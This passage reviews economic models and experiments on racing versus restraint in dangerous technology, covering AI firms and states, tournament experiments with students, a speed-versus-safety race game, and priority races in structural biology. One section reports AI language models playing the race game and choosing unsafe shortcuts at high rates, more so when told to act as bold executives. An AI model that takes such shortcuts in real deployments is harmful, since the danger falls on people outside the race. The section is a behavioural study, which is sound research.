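If news of a stop travels slowly, the firm that stops first falls behind while the danger continues. If the news is slow enough, racing until disaster strikes can be an equilibrium for both firms, and disaster is then certain eventually. With faster news, the firms always stop in the end, but they go somewhat too far because each wants the other to stop first.

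Fudenberg and Koh also consider a technology so dangerous that each firm would prefer to stop at the outset if the other did, but each suspects that its rival is irrational and will never stop. When the firms have little trust in each other's rationality, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At a middling level of trust, they may stop immediately or race until disaster. When trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. At middling levels of trust, faster monitoring can make stopping immediately no longer an equilibrium, because a firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped is tempted to wait and see before stopping itself. Stopping immediately becomes an equilibrium again only when monitoring is faster still.

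### Racing and pacing

A firm might accept a slower pace more readily than stopping for good. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026), the same two economists let each firm change its speed at any moment, from a standstill to full speed. Safety work advances at a constant rate, more slowly than a firm at full speed. There is a hazard only when the more capable firm is ahead of safety work, and it may grow as that firm gets further ahead. The distance between the two firms doesn't affect the hazard. A pause doesn't end the danger immediately in this model, because a system that is already too capable stays dangerous until safety work catches up.

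The economists compare two patterns of behaviour. In the first, both firms always race at full speed. In the second, which they call pacing, the firms advance only as fast as safety work does when they are level and have both reached the threshold. If one firm is behind, it catches up at full speed, and the leader decides whether to wait.

An example with invented figures shows when each pattern is an equilibrium. Suppose a firm at full speed increases its own profits by 40% a year and reduces its rival's by 20% a year. Suppose also that safety work advances half as fast as such a firm, and that the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold.

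- **Hazard below 10% a year: only racing.** When both firms race, their profits grow by 20% a year, and when both pace, by 10%. Pacing costs them more in growth than it saves in danger.
- **Hazard between 10% and 20%: racing or pacing.** Both firms would be better off pacing. But a firm that slows to the speed of safety work while its rival keeps racing gives up 20 points of growth a year, so racing is still the best reply to racing.
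- **Hazard above 20%: only pacing.** A leader at the threshold gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, because nobody is above the threshold until the rival catches up.

Greater danger favours restraint here because a disaster would end each firm's own profits. Faster safety work also favours restraint, because firms then give up less growth by pacing. If safety work advanced three quarters as fast as a firm at full speed, the limits would fall from 10% and 20% to 5% and 10%.

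The model also implies that firms would willingly race at a hazard of 9% a year, because they count only their own lost profits. People outside the industry would have good reason to object. The economists note that firms would find it easier to hold back if they also cared about wider losses.

In the middle region, whether firms hold back depends on where they start. If the hazard is 15% and firms discount future profits by 30% a year, two level firms at the threshold each value pacing at five years of current profits and racing at only four. The threat of a permanent race is then enough to keep both at the slower speed. If they start above the threshold, they have to wait for safety work to catch up. They will wait only if this takes less than about a year, and otherwise they keep racing. An agreement to slow down that would have worked early can therefore fail later, even though the firms'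 preferences haven't changed.

The threat of a race also depends on rivals noticing a breach. In an extension of the model, a firm's new capabilities stay hidden, and bring neither profit nor danger, until the firm deploys them after a fixed delay. During the delay, the firm can build a lead that its rival can't remove by racing later. With the same figures and a hazard of 15%, firms can sustain pacing if the delay is no longer than about three years. At 12%, the limit is about 13 months. Above 20%, they can sustain pacing with any delay, though mutual racing also remains an equilibrium. The economists suggest that firms could shorten the delay by letting outside evaluators such as METR track their unreleased models.

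In some of the one-shot models, two closely matched rivals take more risks when they know each other's capabilities. When the race unfolds over time, the same knowledge supports restraint, because a firm that sees its rival speed up can respond. This benefit depends on whether both firms can recognise the safety threshold, and there is no agreed way to measure that threshold for AI.

### Three laboratories and a common rule

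Gan estimates how much competition shortens the dangerous period between the first AI that can automate machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three laboratories each choose a fixed share of their computing power to devote to research into new capabilities. The danger rises with capability and with the speed of progress, and falls as safety knowledge builds up.

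When the laboratories race, each spends 50% of its computing power on capability research. They get through the period in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. A rule that set the same share for every laboratory to maximise their combined payoff would cut that share to 0.06%. The period would then last 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe would fall to 6%.

These results come from a scenario whose main inputs are assumptions. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed the 50% share, then adjusted the strength of competition until racing laboratories would choose it. The model adds the comparison with a common rule. Even the 69 months depends on computing power doubling every six months throughout, which would multiply it about 2,900 times while the laboratories spent almost none of it on capability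 research. If the rule could delay the finish by no more than a year, the best research share would be 7.7%, and the probability of catastrophe would still be 47%.

A common rule removes two reasons to hurry. One is the contest for a commercial prize, which a laboratory is more likely to win if it arrives earlier. The other is the hazard externality, the part of the danger from one laboratory's speed that falls on the others. Each of the three laboratories takes account of only a third of the hazard it adds. Gan calculates what would happen if one or both of these reasons were removed. The last column gives the reduction in hazard for which a laboratory, or the industry under a common rule, would accept one more month of delay.

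| | Share spent on capability research | Probability of catastrophe | Reduction needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and externality | 50% | 75% | 8.3% |
| Externality only | 0.33% | 12% | 0.75% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | 33% | 2.75% |
| Neither | 0.06% | 6% | 0.25% |

The share of the danger attributed to the contest depends on whether the contest or the externality is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the probability from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the total reduction from removing both. Removing the externality first lowers it to 33%, and removing the contest after that accounts for only 39% of the total reduction.

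The order matters because the contest and the externality reinforce each other. To a laboratory that counts only a third of the hazard, every gain from speed, including the better chance of winning, looks three times as large relative to the hazard. Each figure in the last column is therefore about three times as large with the externality as without it. The contest's share averages 65% over the two orders, but only 44% if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. The model therefore doesn't support a general claim that the contest matters more than the externality.

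A laboratory that slows down alone reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. If it cuts its research share to 0.06%, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction under a common rule. If the prize were smaller relative to what every surviving laboratory keeps, the rivals could even react to a small slowdown by speeding up.

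Rules that only require more safety work also lose part of their effect. If all three laboratories had to spend 25% of their computing power on safety instead of 5%, they would raise their capability research from 50% to 75%, and the probability of catastrophe would be 54%. If research were also limited for all three, the probability would be 4%. Gan therefore does not expect the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which sets no limit on speed, to slow the race.

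Publishing every finding immediately, as noted earlier, would slow the laboratories as much as a common rule, because it ends the contest and also deals with the externality, the other reason to hurry. All the laboratories advance together, so extra research by one of them advances the shared technology only a third as much as the same increase by all three. That laboratory gets a third of the time saved and counts a third of the added hazard, so it weighs speed against danger in the same proportion as the industry would. Publishing late would restore part of the contest, because the laboratory that made a finding would have a head start until it published.

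### When a shared catastrophe cancels out

Greater danger encouraged restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's models. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion for two states that can each deploy AGI. The first to deploy takes the prize, but if the AGI turns out to be unsafe, both suffer the same catastrophe.

Suppose that a state loses 8 points by deploying an AGI and gains 20 if the AGI is safe. The AGI has an 80% chance of being safe. Otherwise, it causes a catastrophe in which each state loses 100 points. A state that deploys expects to lose 12 points. A state that lets its rival deploy expects to lose 20, because it faces the same 20% chance of catastrophe and has no chance of the 20-point gain. Deploying is therefore better by 8 points. If each state lost 1,000 points in a catastrophe, the expected losses would be 192 and 200, and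 the difference would still be 8, because the chance of catastrophe is the same whichever state deploys.

In this example, each state does better by moving first than by letting its rival do so if a safe AGI is worth more than 10 points. But deployment has a positive expected value only if a safe AGI is worth more than 35 points. Tan calls the range between these figures the "suicide region" because each state would deploy first even though it expects to lose by doing so. A worse catastrophe widens the region by raising its upper limit. With a loss of 1,000 points, the region runs from 10 to 260.

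If one state thinks its rival is less careful, the cost no longer cancels out, and the model becomes more alarming. A state that thinks its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70% chance would rather deploy a worthless AGI (an expected loss of 28 points) than let the rival deploy (30 points). A worse catastrophe would make this state hurry more. But if it thought its rival's AGI had a 90% chance of being safe, it would hold back, because it would expect to lose 10 points by letting the rival deploy and 12 by deploying its own AGI worth 20.

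Tan proposes dividing the prize more evenly. In the first example, guaranteeing the second state about 42% of the AGI's value would delay deployment until the two states together expected to gain. A penalty only on the state that deployed an unsafe AGI would also work, but it would have to be twice each state's loss from the catastrophe. Tan concedes that nobody could post a bond large enough to cover a global catastrophe.

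The cancellation holds only if the rival will deploy anyway. If neither state deployed, each would score zero, which is better than losing 12 points. A state sure that its rival would hold back would therefore hold back too.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the research institute RAND, models two countries that choose between normal and accelerated development. If either accelerates, both bear a shared cost when AGI arrives. For example, if being first is worth 100 points and being second 20, a country that raises its chance of being first from 50% to 75% by accelerating alone gains an average of 20 points, before subtracting the shared cost.

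If the shared cost is below 20, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is above 20, they are in a stag hunt, and both developing at the normal pace is an equilibrium. In both games, as with the battery teams, a country does better by accelerating if its rival accelerates, here by 20 points. Tan's result therefore covers only the half of this table in which the rival has already decided to go ahead.

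Tan attributes the disagreement to timing, saying that Abraham and colleagues describe countries that have yet to decide whether to race, while Tan's states are already racing. Timing can't be the whole explanation, because the firms in *Racing to Ruin* are also in the middle of a race and can still stop together. They can do so because each sees the other stop and has time to respond. In Tan's model, the first deployment ends the race, so nobody can respond to it.

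Abraham and colleagues also consider a race that lasts many rounds, with some chance of AGI arriving in each round. Until then, the countries earn money from ordinary AI. If AGI is probably many rounds away, and the countries do better in the meantime if both hold back than if both accelerate, each can deter the other by threatening to accelerate permanently. The threat weakens when AGI is likely to arrive soon, because fewer rounds remain in which to carry it out. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a later RAND paper, Root (2026) adds risks that accumulate along the way and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

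### Why two self-interested states might pause

Like Tan, Roussel and colleagues model a single decision, but they conclude that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in each state's own interest. In their model, a state that pauses may still win, and if it does, it causes no catastrophe. Pausing therefore reduces the danger even when the rival races.

Their formulas give the size of this effect for two equally capable states when luck plays little part. The probability of catastrophe is 15% if both race, about 12% if one pauses, and zero if both pause. A state that pauses while its rival races lowers the probability of catastrophe by only about 3 percentage points, and its chance of winning falls from 50% to 18%. If its rival has already paused, pausing too removes the remaining 12% risk and lowers its chance of winning from 82% to 50%.

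This is why the two thresholds given earlier, 8.9 for pausing alone and 1.6 for a mutual pause, are so far apart. Between these thresholds the states are in a stag hunt, so self-interested states may settle on a moratorium, but they may also keep racing.

Both thresholds fall if less depends on winning. If a safe loss is worth 30% as much as a safe win, they drop to about 5.9 and 0.8. They also fall if the outcome is more random, because a state then gains less by hurrying. In Tan's model, by contrast, the winner takes everything and the first to deploy is certain to win.

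In this model, a state may keep racing even when it is far behind, whereas a large lead can end a patent race. Suppose one state is so far ahead that it would win 95% of the time if both took equal care. The leader pauses whatever the laggard does, but the laggard keeps racing unless a catastrophe is about 3.9 times as bad as a safe win is good. A laggard in a patent race gives up to save its research budget, but the only drawback of racing in this model is the added danger. A model that included the expense of trying to catch up might give a different answer.

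Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because fear of losing control of AI has grown. They cite expert statements, opinion polls and the creation of government safety institutes. These are evidence of greater concern, but not of how any government would compare a catastrophe with a rival's victory, and the thresholds depend on that comparison.

The opposite conclusions therefore come mainly from different assumptions about what happens when one side holds back. If its rival deploys the same dangerous system at the same time anyway, restraint hurts the side that holds back and brings no benefit. If the rival might fail, needs time to catch up, or would slow down in response, restraint can reduce the danger. The first assumption fits best when both competitors are ready to deploy, and the second when neither is close. A single race could move from one situation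 to the other. Tan expects reliable monitoring to calm a race while the rival is far from being able to deploy, but to set off a sprint when a laggard learns that its rival is almost there.

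## Laboratory experiments with people and AI models

Researchers can check the models in the last two sections against real people's choices. Most of the experiments are tournaments in which only the top performers win a prize. They rarely mention technology, but they test whether people take more risks when competing for such prizes.

### Gambling to win a tournament

Some people gamble in a competition even when gambling makes them less likely to win. In *No guts, no glory*, Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015) had 192 Norwegian students play 15 rounds in fixed groups. Each student started every round with 100 points and could bet any number of them on a lottery. The lottery had a 20% chance of paying four times the bet and otherwise paid nothing. The student with the most points at the end of the round won a cash prize, and the others got nothing.

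The best choice is always to bet nothing. In a group of four, a student who bets nothing while the other three bet will win whenever all three bets fail, which happens 51% of the time. The student with the largest bet wins only if it pays off, which happens 20% of the time. If all four bet nothing, a random draw gives each a 25% chance, which is still better than 20%. Most students bet anyway:

| Tournament | Average bet | Share of bets that were zero |
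|---|---|---|
| Two contestants | 18 | 63% |
| Four contestants | 37 | 28% |
| Four contestants, who learn the winner's score | 50 | 20% |

Some students learned to stop betting, but others bet more as the rounds went on. Among those who found out the winner's score and never bet zero, the average bet rose from 67 points in the first five rounds to 81 in the last five. Students also tended to bet more after a round with a high winning score. They bet about the same when the lottery paid ten times the bet instead of four, which suggests they weren't confusing winning points with winning the prize.

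Students in groups of four had less reason to avoid the mistake of betting than students in pairs, which weakens the comparison between the two group sizes. Against rivals who bet nothing, a bet lowers a student's chance of winning from 50% to 20% in a pair, but only from 25% to 20% in a group of four. The effect of learning the winner's score is better evidence, because the odds and the group size stayed the same.

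An earlier experiment by the same economists included people with no rival at all. Eriksen and Kvaløy (2012), in *Myopic risk-taking in tournaments*, gave 280 students 100 points in each of nine rounds. Students lost whatever they staked two times out of three and otherwise gained 2.5 times the stake. The economists paid 160 of the students for their own results. They put the other 120 in groups of three, where only the student with the highest total after nine rounds won the prize of 600 kroner. Half the students in each condition chose a stake every round and saw the results each time. The rest chose, and saw results, only every third round. The average stakes were:

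| | Choosing every round | Choosing every third round |
|---|---|---|
| Paid for own result | 49 | 59 |
| Only the best of three wins | 60 | 55 |

Competition raised students' stakes by about 11 points when they could watch their rivals and react every round. When they could react only every third round, stakes were lower with competition, but over all nine rounds this difference could easily be due to chance. The statistical test for the 11-point increase treats each student's nine choices as if nine different students had made them, so it overstates how certain the increase is. The gamble returned an average gain of 17 points for every 100 staked, so a student who staked more because of a rival was taking more risk but not necessarily making a mistake.

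Students who were behind staked more than those who were ahead. Among students who chose every round, those behind staked 68 points on average and those ahead staked 47. Among students who chose every third round, the same difference appeared only in the last three rounds. Second place paid nothing, so a student who was about to lose had little reason to protect it. Similarly, the laggard in *Safety Not Guaranteed* gambles because losing is so costly.

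A leader's best strategy also depends on whether the rivals' gambles succeed or fail together. If two companies bet on the same unproven method, it will work for both or for neither, so a leader that copies the laggard's gamble keeps its lead. If they bet on unrelated methods, the leader may do better to play safe. Nieken and Sliwka (2010), in *Risk-taking tournaments*, modelled two contestants who each choose between a risky and a safe strategy, and found that the best choice depends on how correlated the gambles' outcomes are and on the size of the lead. Participants in their experiment mostly behaved as the model predicted.

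Schedlinsky, Sommer and Wöhrmann (2016) found in *Risk-taking in tournaments* that people took more risk when a smaller proportion of contestants could win, and that they relied on simple rules of thumb instead of thinking through what their competitors would do.

The patent-race model in Harris and Vickers's *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987) predicts that competitors make more effort when the race is close, and that the leader makes more effort than the follower. Zizzo tested the model with paid participants in *Racing with uncertainty* (2001) and found little support for it. Leaders did not invest more than followers who were reasonably close, and the race did not turn into a monopoly as the gap widened. Competitors who were level did invest more near the end, as predicted, but participants generally invested more as they progressed, whatever the gap. The prediction that a laggard soon gives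 up may therefore be a poor guide to how people compete.

### A laboratory race between speed and safety

None of these experiments asks people to choose between moving fast and working safely. Domingos and Han built one that does, and described it in July 2026 in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They paired people online and asked each to run a company in a technology race. The rules were:

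- In each round, both companies choose Safe (1 step forward) or Unsafe (1.5 steps) at the same time.
- The race lasts at least five rounds. From the fifth onwards, each round has a 20% chance of being the last, so a race lasts nine rounds on average.
- The company that has gone furthest wins 100 points, worth £2. If the companies tie, they split the prize.
- A company that wins or ties may then suffer a setback and lose everything it earned in the race. The chance of a setback is the maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the company chose Unsafe. The maximum was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

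Companies also earn a few points each round:

| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **You choose Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **You choose Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

Before the setback, a company earns more points by choosing Unsafe, whatever its rival does, and two companies that both choose Unsafe earn more than two that both choose Safe. The setback can reverse this. Over nine rounds, two companies that always choose Safe have an expected score of 59 points each. For two that always choose Unsafe, the expected score is 61 points each if the maximum risk is 10%, 27 if it is 60%, and 7 if it is 90%.

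Domingos and Han recruited 471 people, and their main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 of them. The results supported neither of the two main hypotheses they had registered before collecting data. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but people chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both groups. They also expected people's general appetite for risk to predict their choices. Before the race, each person picked one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70. Those who picked riskier gambles were no more likely to choose Unsafe.

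The first result is less surprising given the expected payoff of a single shortcut. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, the maximum risk is 90%, and the rival always chooses Safe. A company that chooses Unsafe once finishes half a step ahead and wins the whole prize. It earns 110.4 points but has a 10% chance of losing them, so its expected payoff is about 99 points, compared with 59 if it always chose Safe and 12 if it always chose Unsafe. With a maximum risk of 60%, the expected payoff of choosing Unsafe once is about 103 points, so a single shortcut is almost equally attractive at either risk level.

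But people took far more than one shortcut. A winner who chose Unsafe in 56% of rounds faced a 34% chance of a setback in the 60% group and a 50% chance in the 90% group. On average, people in the 90% group were no more careful than those in the 60% group.

After seeing these results, Domingos and Han added the group with a maximum risk of 10%. People in it chose Unsafe 64% of the time, somewhat more than in the other groups. (One figure caption gives the opposite direction, but the averages are clear.) The difference is weak evidence that people respond to the level of risk, because the researchers ran the groups at different times and with different mixes of people. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group, 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. In regressions that account for nationality and other characteristics, the differences between risk levels are too small to distinguish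 from chance.

### What the rival did, and who was behind

Domingos and Han then looked for patterns they had not predicted. The clearest was that people were more likely to choose Unsafe after their rival had. When a participant had just chosen Safe and the companies were about level, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe rather than Safe. In the planned analysis, which accounts for some pairs choosing Unsafe more often than others throughout, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high. If the rival's move had no effect, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time.

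The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both companies had just chosen Safe, a participant's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a third higher for each step they were behind. This result is barely significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.048), and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out the participant's first move (p = 0.113). The pattern reversed after a participant's own Unsafe move, when those further ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again. In a simpler analysis that averages over these situations, participants who were behind were no more likely to choose Unsafe than those who were ahead.

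Part of the difficulty is that Unsafe moves put a company ahead, so people who like to play Unsafe will often be in the lead. This can hide any tendency of laggards to take risks. Researchers could separate the effect of being behind from players' taste for risk by giving one randomly chosen company a head start. Eriksen and Kvaløy found a clearer difference between leaders and laggards in their tournaments, which come somewhat closer to this design because luck in the lottery did much to decide who was ahead.

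Unsafe choices are also an imperfect measure of how much danger people accept. Only a company that wins or ties can suffer a setback, so a company that expects to lose can choose Unsafe at no risk. Suppose the rival chooses Unsafe in all nine rounds and the maximum risk is 90%. A company that does the same ties and has an expected score of 7 points. A company that chooses Unsafe in eight rounds and Safe in one finishes half a step behind, so it has no chance of a setback and keeps 16.6 points. For this reason, some of the Unsafe choices by people who were behind may have been sensible and need not reflect fear of losing.

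The experiment can't show that competition makes people take more risks, because every participant had a rival and the rewards for winning never changed. Testing that would require a group who developed the same technology alone. The experiment also can't show whether people would endanger others, since a setback hurt only the company that suffered it. People might be more careful if their shortcuts could harm strangers, or less careful if somebody else would suffer most of the harm.

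Participants also saw their rival's moves, earnings, accumulated risk and position after every round, so the experiment doesn't test how people act on a mistaken belief about a competitor. Researchers could test this by showing some participants a false or uncertain report of the rival's progress while keeping the actual race the same.

### AI models in the same race

Researchers sometimes use AI language models as cheap substitutes for human participants. In August 2026, a team that included Domingos and Han had several models play the race game and compared them with the people in the original experiment. *Humans Are More Diverse* reports that seven models, each playing against a copy of itself, behaved very differently from one another. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and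 between 73% and 83% for the three Gemini models. People averaged 56%.

The models also responded differently to the maximum risk. The table gives the share of Unsafe choices for five of them, for people, and for the evolutionary model behind the game at its main settings:

| | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 14% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
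| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| Evolutionary model | 99% | 98% | 2% |

GPT-5.4-nano comes closest to the human averages, but averages don't show how much people vary. The researchers sorted the players' first five rounds into 11 common patterns. People showed all 11, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three. A researcher who replaced human participants with copies of one model would therefore miss much of the variety in how people compete.

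People's next moves depended mainly on what their rival had just done. Claude Sonnet 5 showed a similar pattern, while GPT-5-nano's choices had more to do with the gap between the companies. Such comparisons can mislead when a model plays against itself. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost always at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. Because both copies responded to the risk in the same way, each appeared to follow the other.

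A model can also make a valid move without understanding the race. To check for this, the researchers asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model outside the seven, 685 questions about the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time and always gave the correct payoff for a single round. But it worked out the current state of the race correctly only 37% of the time, updated it correctly after a move 22% of the time, and calculated an expected payoff correctly 17% of the time. These results give reason to doubt that small models plan ahead in such games. They don't show whether the seven models could follow the race, because the researchers didn't give them this test.

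Changes that should make no difference also affected the models' play. In one test, the researchers replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q and told the story of the race in several ways. Six of the stories changed the model's play from what it was under a neutral description when P meant Safe, but none did when Q meant Safe, although the game was the same. The model also failed a test of whether it understood this version, so its moves are poor evidence of what it would choose if it understood the game.

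Instructions had a much larger effect. The researchers told models to act as executives with different appetites for risk. Changing the role from the most cautious executive to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A low Unsafe rate in this game therefore doesn't show that a model will be cautious when a company gives it a different role.

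The team also ran races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano between 84% and 87%. Neither model's rate rose or fell steadily as rivals were added. But the payoffs and the length of the instructions also changed with the number of players, so these results can't settle whether more competitors make a race more dangerous, a question on which economic models disagree.

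### Role-play exercises

Players in the race game could not negotiate, share research or spy on each other, but role-play exercises allow much more of this. In Intelligence Rising, a game about possible futures of AI, people play the leaders of states and companies, while facilitators guide the story and judge what the players' actions achieve. Gruetzemacher, Avin, Fox and Saeri (2025), in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, draw on facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years. They describe races as destabilising and report that players repeatedly reached international agreements but had trouble making them last.

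A facilitated game can reveal moves that a formal model leaves out and show where a plan is likely to fail. If players agree to pause and then argue over how to inspect each other's laboratories, people drafting a real agreement know to settle inspections first. Players can also explain why they distrusted a rival, which a record of Safe and Unsafe choices doesn't show.

Such a game can't show how likely real leaders are to race. Its designers decide how fast the technology improves and how dangerous a shortcut is, so players who race may just be responding to rules that reward speed. The facilitators who report the patterns also influence how each game goes, and players know that a catastrophe in the game won't hurt them. Organisers could get better evidence by running the same scenario with and without a close rival, assigning players at random, and having outsiders score how much risk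 each group took.

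## Measurements of working scientists: the race to publish first

Participants in the race game stood to win or lose a few pounds. Working scientists who race to publish a finding compete for credit, which affects whether they get jobs and grants. These contests, called priority races, are usually hard to measure because few fields record when each team did its work, who else was working on the same problem, and how good each team's work was.

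Structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and other large molecules, is an exception. To find a protein's shape, a team usually grows the protein into crystals, fires X-rays at them, and fits a three-dimensional model to the resulting pattern. Better crystals give sharper data and more work on the model gives a closer fit, so extra time tends to improve the result. Most journals require the team to deposit its model in the Protein Data Bank, a worldwide archive founded in 1971, before publishing its paper. The archive keeps the deposit hidden until the paper comes out, or for a year if no paper is published.

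The archive records when a team collected its X-ray data, when it deposited the model and when the model became public. It also groups near-identical proteins, so researchers can find teams working on the same protein at the same time. Its software gives each model three scores that a team can't raise by describing its work more favourably: how fine the detail in the data is, how well the model predicts data held back for testing, and how many of its angles are physically unlikely.

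### Improving the work or publishing now

In *Race to the Bottom*, the economists Hill and Stein (2025) model a scientist who has started a project and must decide when to publish. Spending more time improves the work, with diminishing returns, but a rival may publish first. The scientist knows the probability that a rival has started the same project, but not when the rival started or how far they have progressed.

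The scientist should keep working as long as another month improves the work by a larger percentage than it lowers the expected reward. If *m* is the time spent and *Q* the quality reached, the scientist stops when

*Q*′(*m*)/*Q*(*m*) = *r* + *gL* / (∆(2 − *gL*)).

Here *r* is the ordinary loss from delay, *g* is the chance that a rival has started, and *L* is the share of the reward lost by coming second. The rival can start up to ∆ months before or after the scientist.

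Suppose the gap between the work and perfect quality halves every eight months, and the value of publishing falls by 1% with each month of delay. A scientist with no rival publishes after 26 months, at 90% of perfect quality. If there is a 50% chance of a rival who started up to a year earlier or later, and the second to publish gets nothing, the scientist publishes after 14 months, at 70%. Hill and Stein show that a planner who didn't care who came first would choose 26 months in both cases.

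The importance of the project doesn't appear in the formula, because it raises the value of good work and the loss from being beaten in the same proportion. But important projects attract more rivals, which increases *g*. The model therefore predicts that scientists will rush the most promising projects most and do them worst. Unlike laggards in some patent-race models, scientists in this model don't drop out, because they can't see who is ahead.

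### Important proteins and hurried models

Hill and Stein measured how promising a protein was by predicting its citations from what scientists knew beforehand, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it. They compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with proteins at the 10th. They counted a race whenever the losing team had deposited its model before the winner's became public.

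The main comparison covers 16,215 newly solved proteins from ordinary university and company teams. About 6% of low-potential proteins were in a race, and the share was 3.8 percentage points higher among high-potential proteins. Teams went from X-ray data to deposit about two and a half months faster for high-potential proteins, and their models of these proteins scored 0.7 standard deviations lower on an index of the three quality measures.

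Adjusting for protein size, which strongly predicts quality, reduced the difference in quality between models of high- and low-potential proteins by only about a tenth. This suggests that the difference does not arise mainly because important proteins are harder to solve. Among models produced by the same laboratory head, those for high-potential proteins were still about half a standard deviation worse than those for low-potential ones, so careless scientists choosing important proteins is unlikely to be the full explanation either.

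Structural genomics groups, which governments funded to solve the structures of a wide range of proteins, provide a further check. They published papers on only 19% of the structures they solved, compared with 83% for other teams, so they had less reason to fear being beaten to publication. The figures below show how time and quality changed from low-potential to high-potential proteins.

| | Time from data to deposit | Quality (standard deviations) |
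|---|---|---|
| Ordinary teams | 2.5 months shorter | 0.65 lower |
| Structural genomics groups | 1.8 months longer | 0.26 lower |
| Difference | 4.3 months | 0.39 |

If important proteins are harder in some way that the size measures miss, they should be harder for both kinds of team. The difference between the two kinds of team would then be the effect of competition. Hill and Stein consider 0.39 a cautious estimate, because the structural genomics groups may have competed a little too.

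The estimate could also be too high. A group that aims to cover many proteins can drop a difficult one, while a university laboratory may persist with it because it is important. The hardest important proteins would then lower only the university laboratories' scores. Structural genomics groups also deposited their models about a year sooner on average, largely because they seldom wrote papers, and those models were no lower in quality. A short time between data and deposit therefore doesn't necessarily indicate careless work. That interval also leaves out the time spent growing crystals, which strongly affects quality.

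In the most direct test, teams in actual races deposited their models about five months sooner than other teams, but the quality was almost the same. Hill and Stein argue that a race identified afterwards is a poor measure of the competition a team expected, since many teams fear rivals who never appear. This is plausible, but it leaves only indirect comparisons as evidence that competition affects quality.

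One of these uses human proteins, which are 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race. Hill and Stein estimate that the extra competition shortens the work by about two months and lowers quality by 0.2 standard deviations. But the same estimate implies that raising the chance of a race from zero to 100% would lower quality by seven standard deviations. That is implausibly large, so either the count of races misses most of the competition or human proteins differ in some other way that affects quality.

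### Changing the belief and nothing else

Hill and Stein also ran an experiment that varied only the belief about a rival. They asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results. A random half read that a very similar project elsewhere was unlikely (less than a 10% chance), and the rest read that one was almost certain (more than 90%). The first group said they would take 17 months to finish, and the second group said 11 months.

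The planned checks changed much less. An index of six precautions, including repeating key experiments and reviewing the analysis, was only 3.4% lower in the group with a likely rival. The drop was between 5% and 10% for repeating the main experiment and running additional ones. These biologists expected to save a third of the time while keeping nearly all their checks. They may have planned to work longer hours or attempt less, or they may have been reluctant to admit to cutting corners.

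More than 8,000 scientists, mostly in other fields, answered the same questions. When a rival was likely, scientists in every field planned to take less time, and those in nearly all fields planned fewer checks. This is good evidence that believing in a rival makes scientists intend to hurry, although fewer than one in ten of those invited replied, and they had nothing at stake when planning an imaginary project.

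### The cost of repairing rushed work

A rough model may be enough to show what a protein does, but designing a drug to fit the protein takes more detail. By one published standard, about 35% of the ordinary teams' structures were not detailed enough for drug design. Replacing each protein's first model with the best one later teams have deposited recovers about three quarters of the quality lost to racing. The first improvement appears after 3.1 years on average and usually requires new crystals and a new experiment.

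Hill and Stein estimate that this repeat work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. The low estimate includes only the 18,963 repeat structures that passed the strictest test of improvement, at $80,000 each. The high estimate includes all 54,816 repeats, at $160,000 each.

This estimate is the least secure of Hill and Stein's results because it attributes all the repeat work to racing. Teams also solve a protein's structure again to see it attached to another molecule, and methods have improved over fifty years, so some better models would have appeared anyway. The estimate also leaves out the benefit of having a usable model sooner and the harm to drug research from waiting for a good one. They present it only as an order of magnitude.

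### What losing costs and what scientists expect

How much a scientist should hurry depends on what second place is worth. Hill and Stein (2025) measured this in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, using 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017, which involved about 5% of all projects. In each race, both teams had deposited their models before either knew of the other's result.

In one case, a team at Leiden University collected its data in February 2012, seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine did. The Irvine team deposited its model a week before the Leiden team, and its structure became public two months before Leiden's. *Science* published the Irvine paper, which received 52 citations in five years. The Leiden paper appeared in a more specialised journal and received 39.

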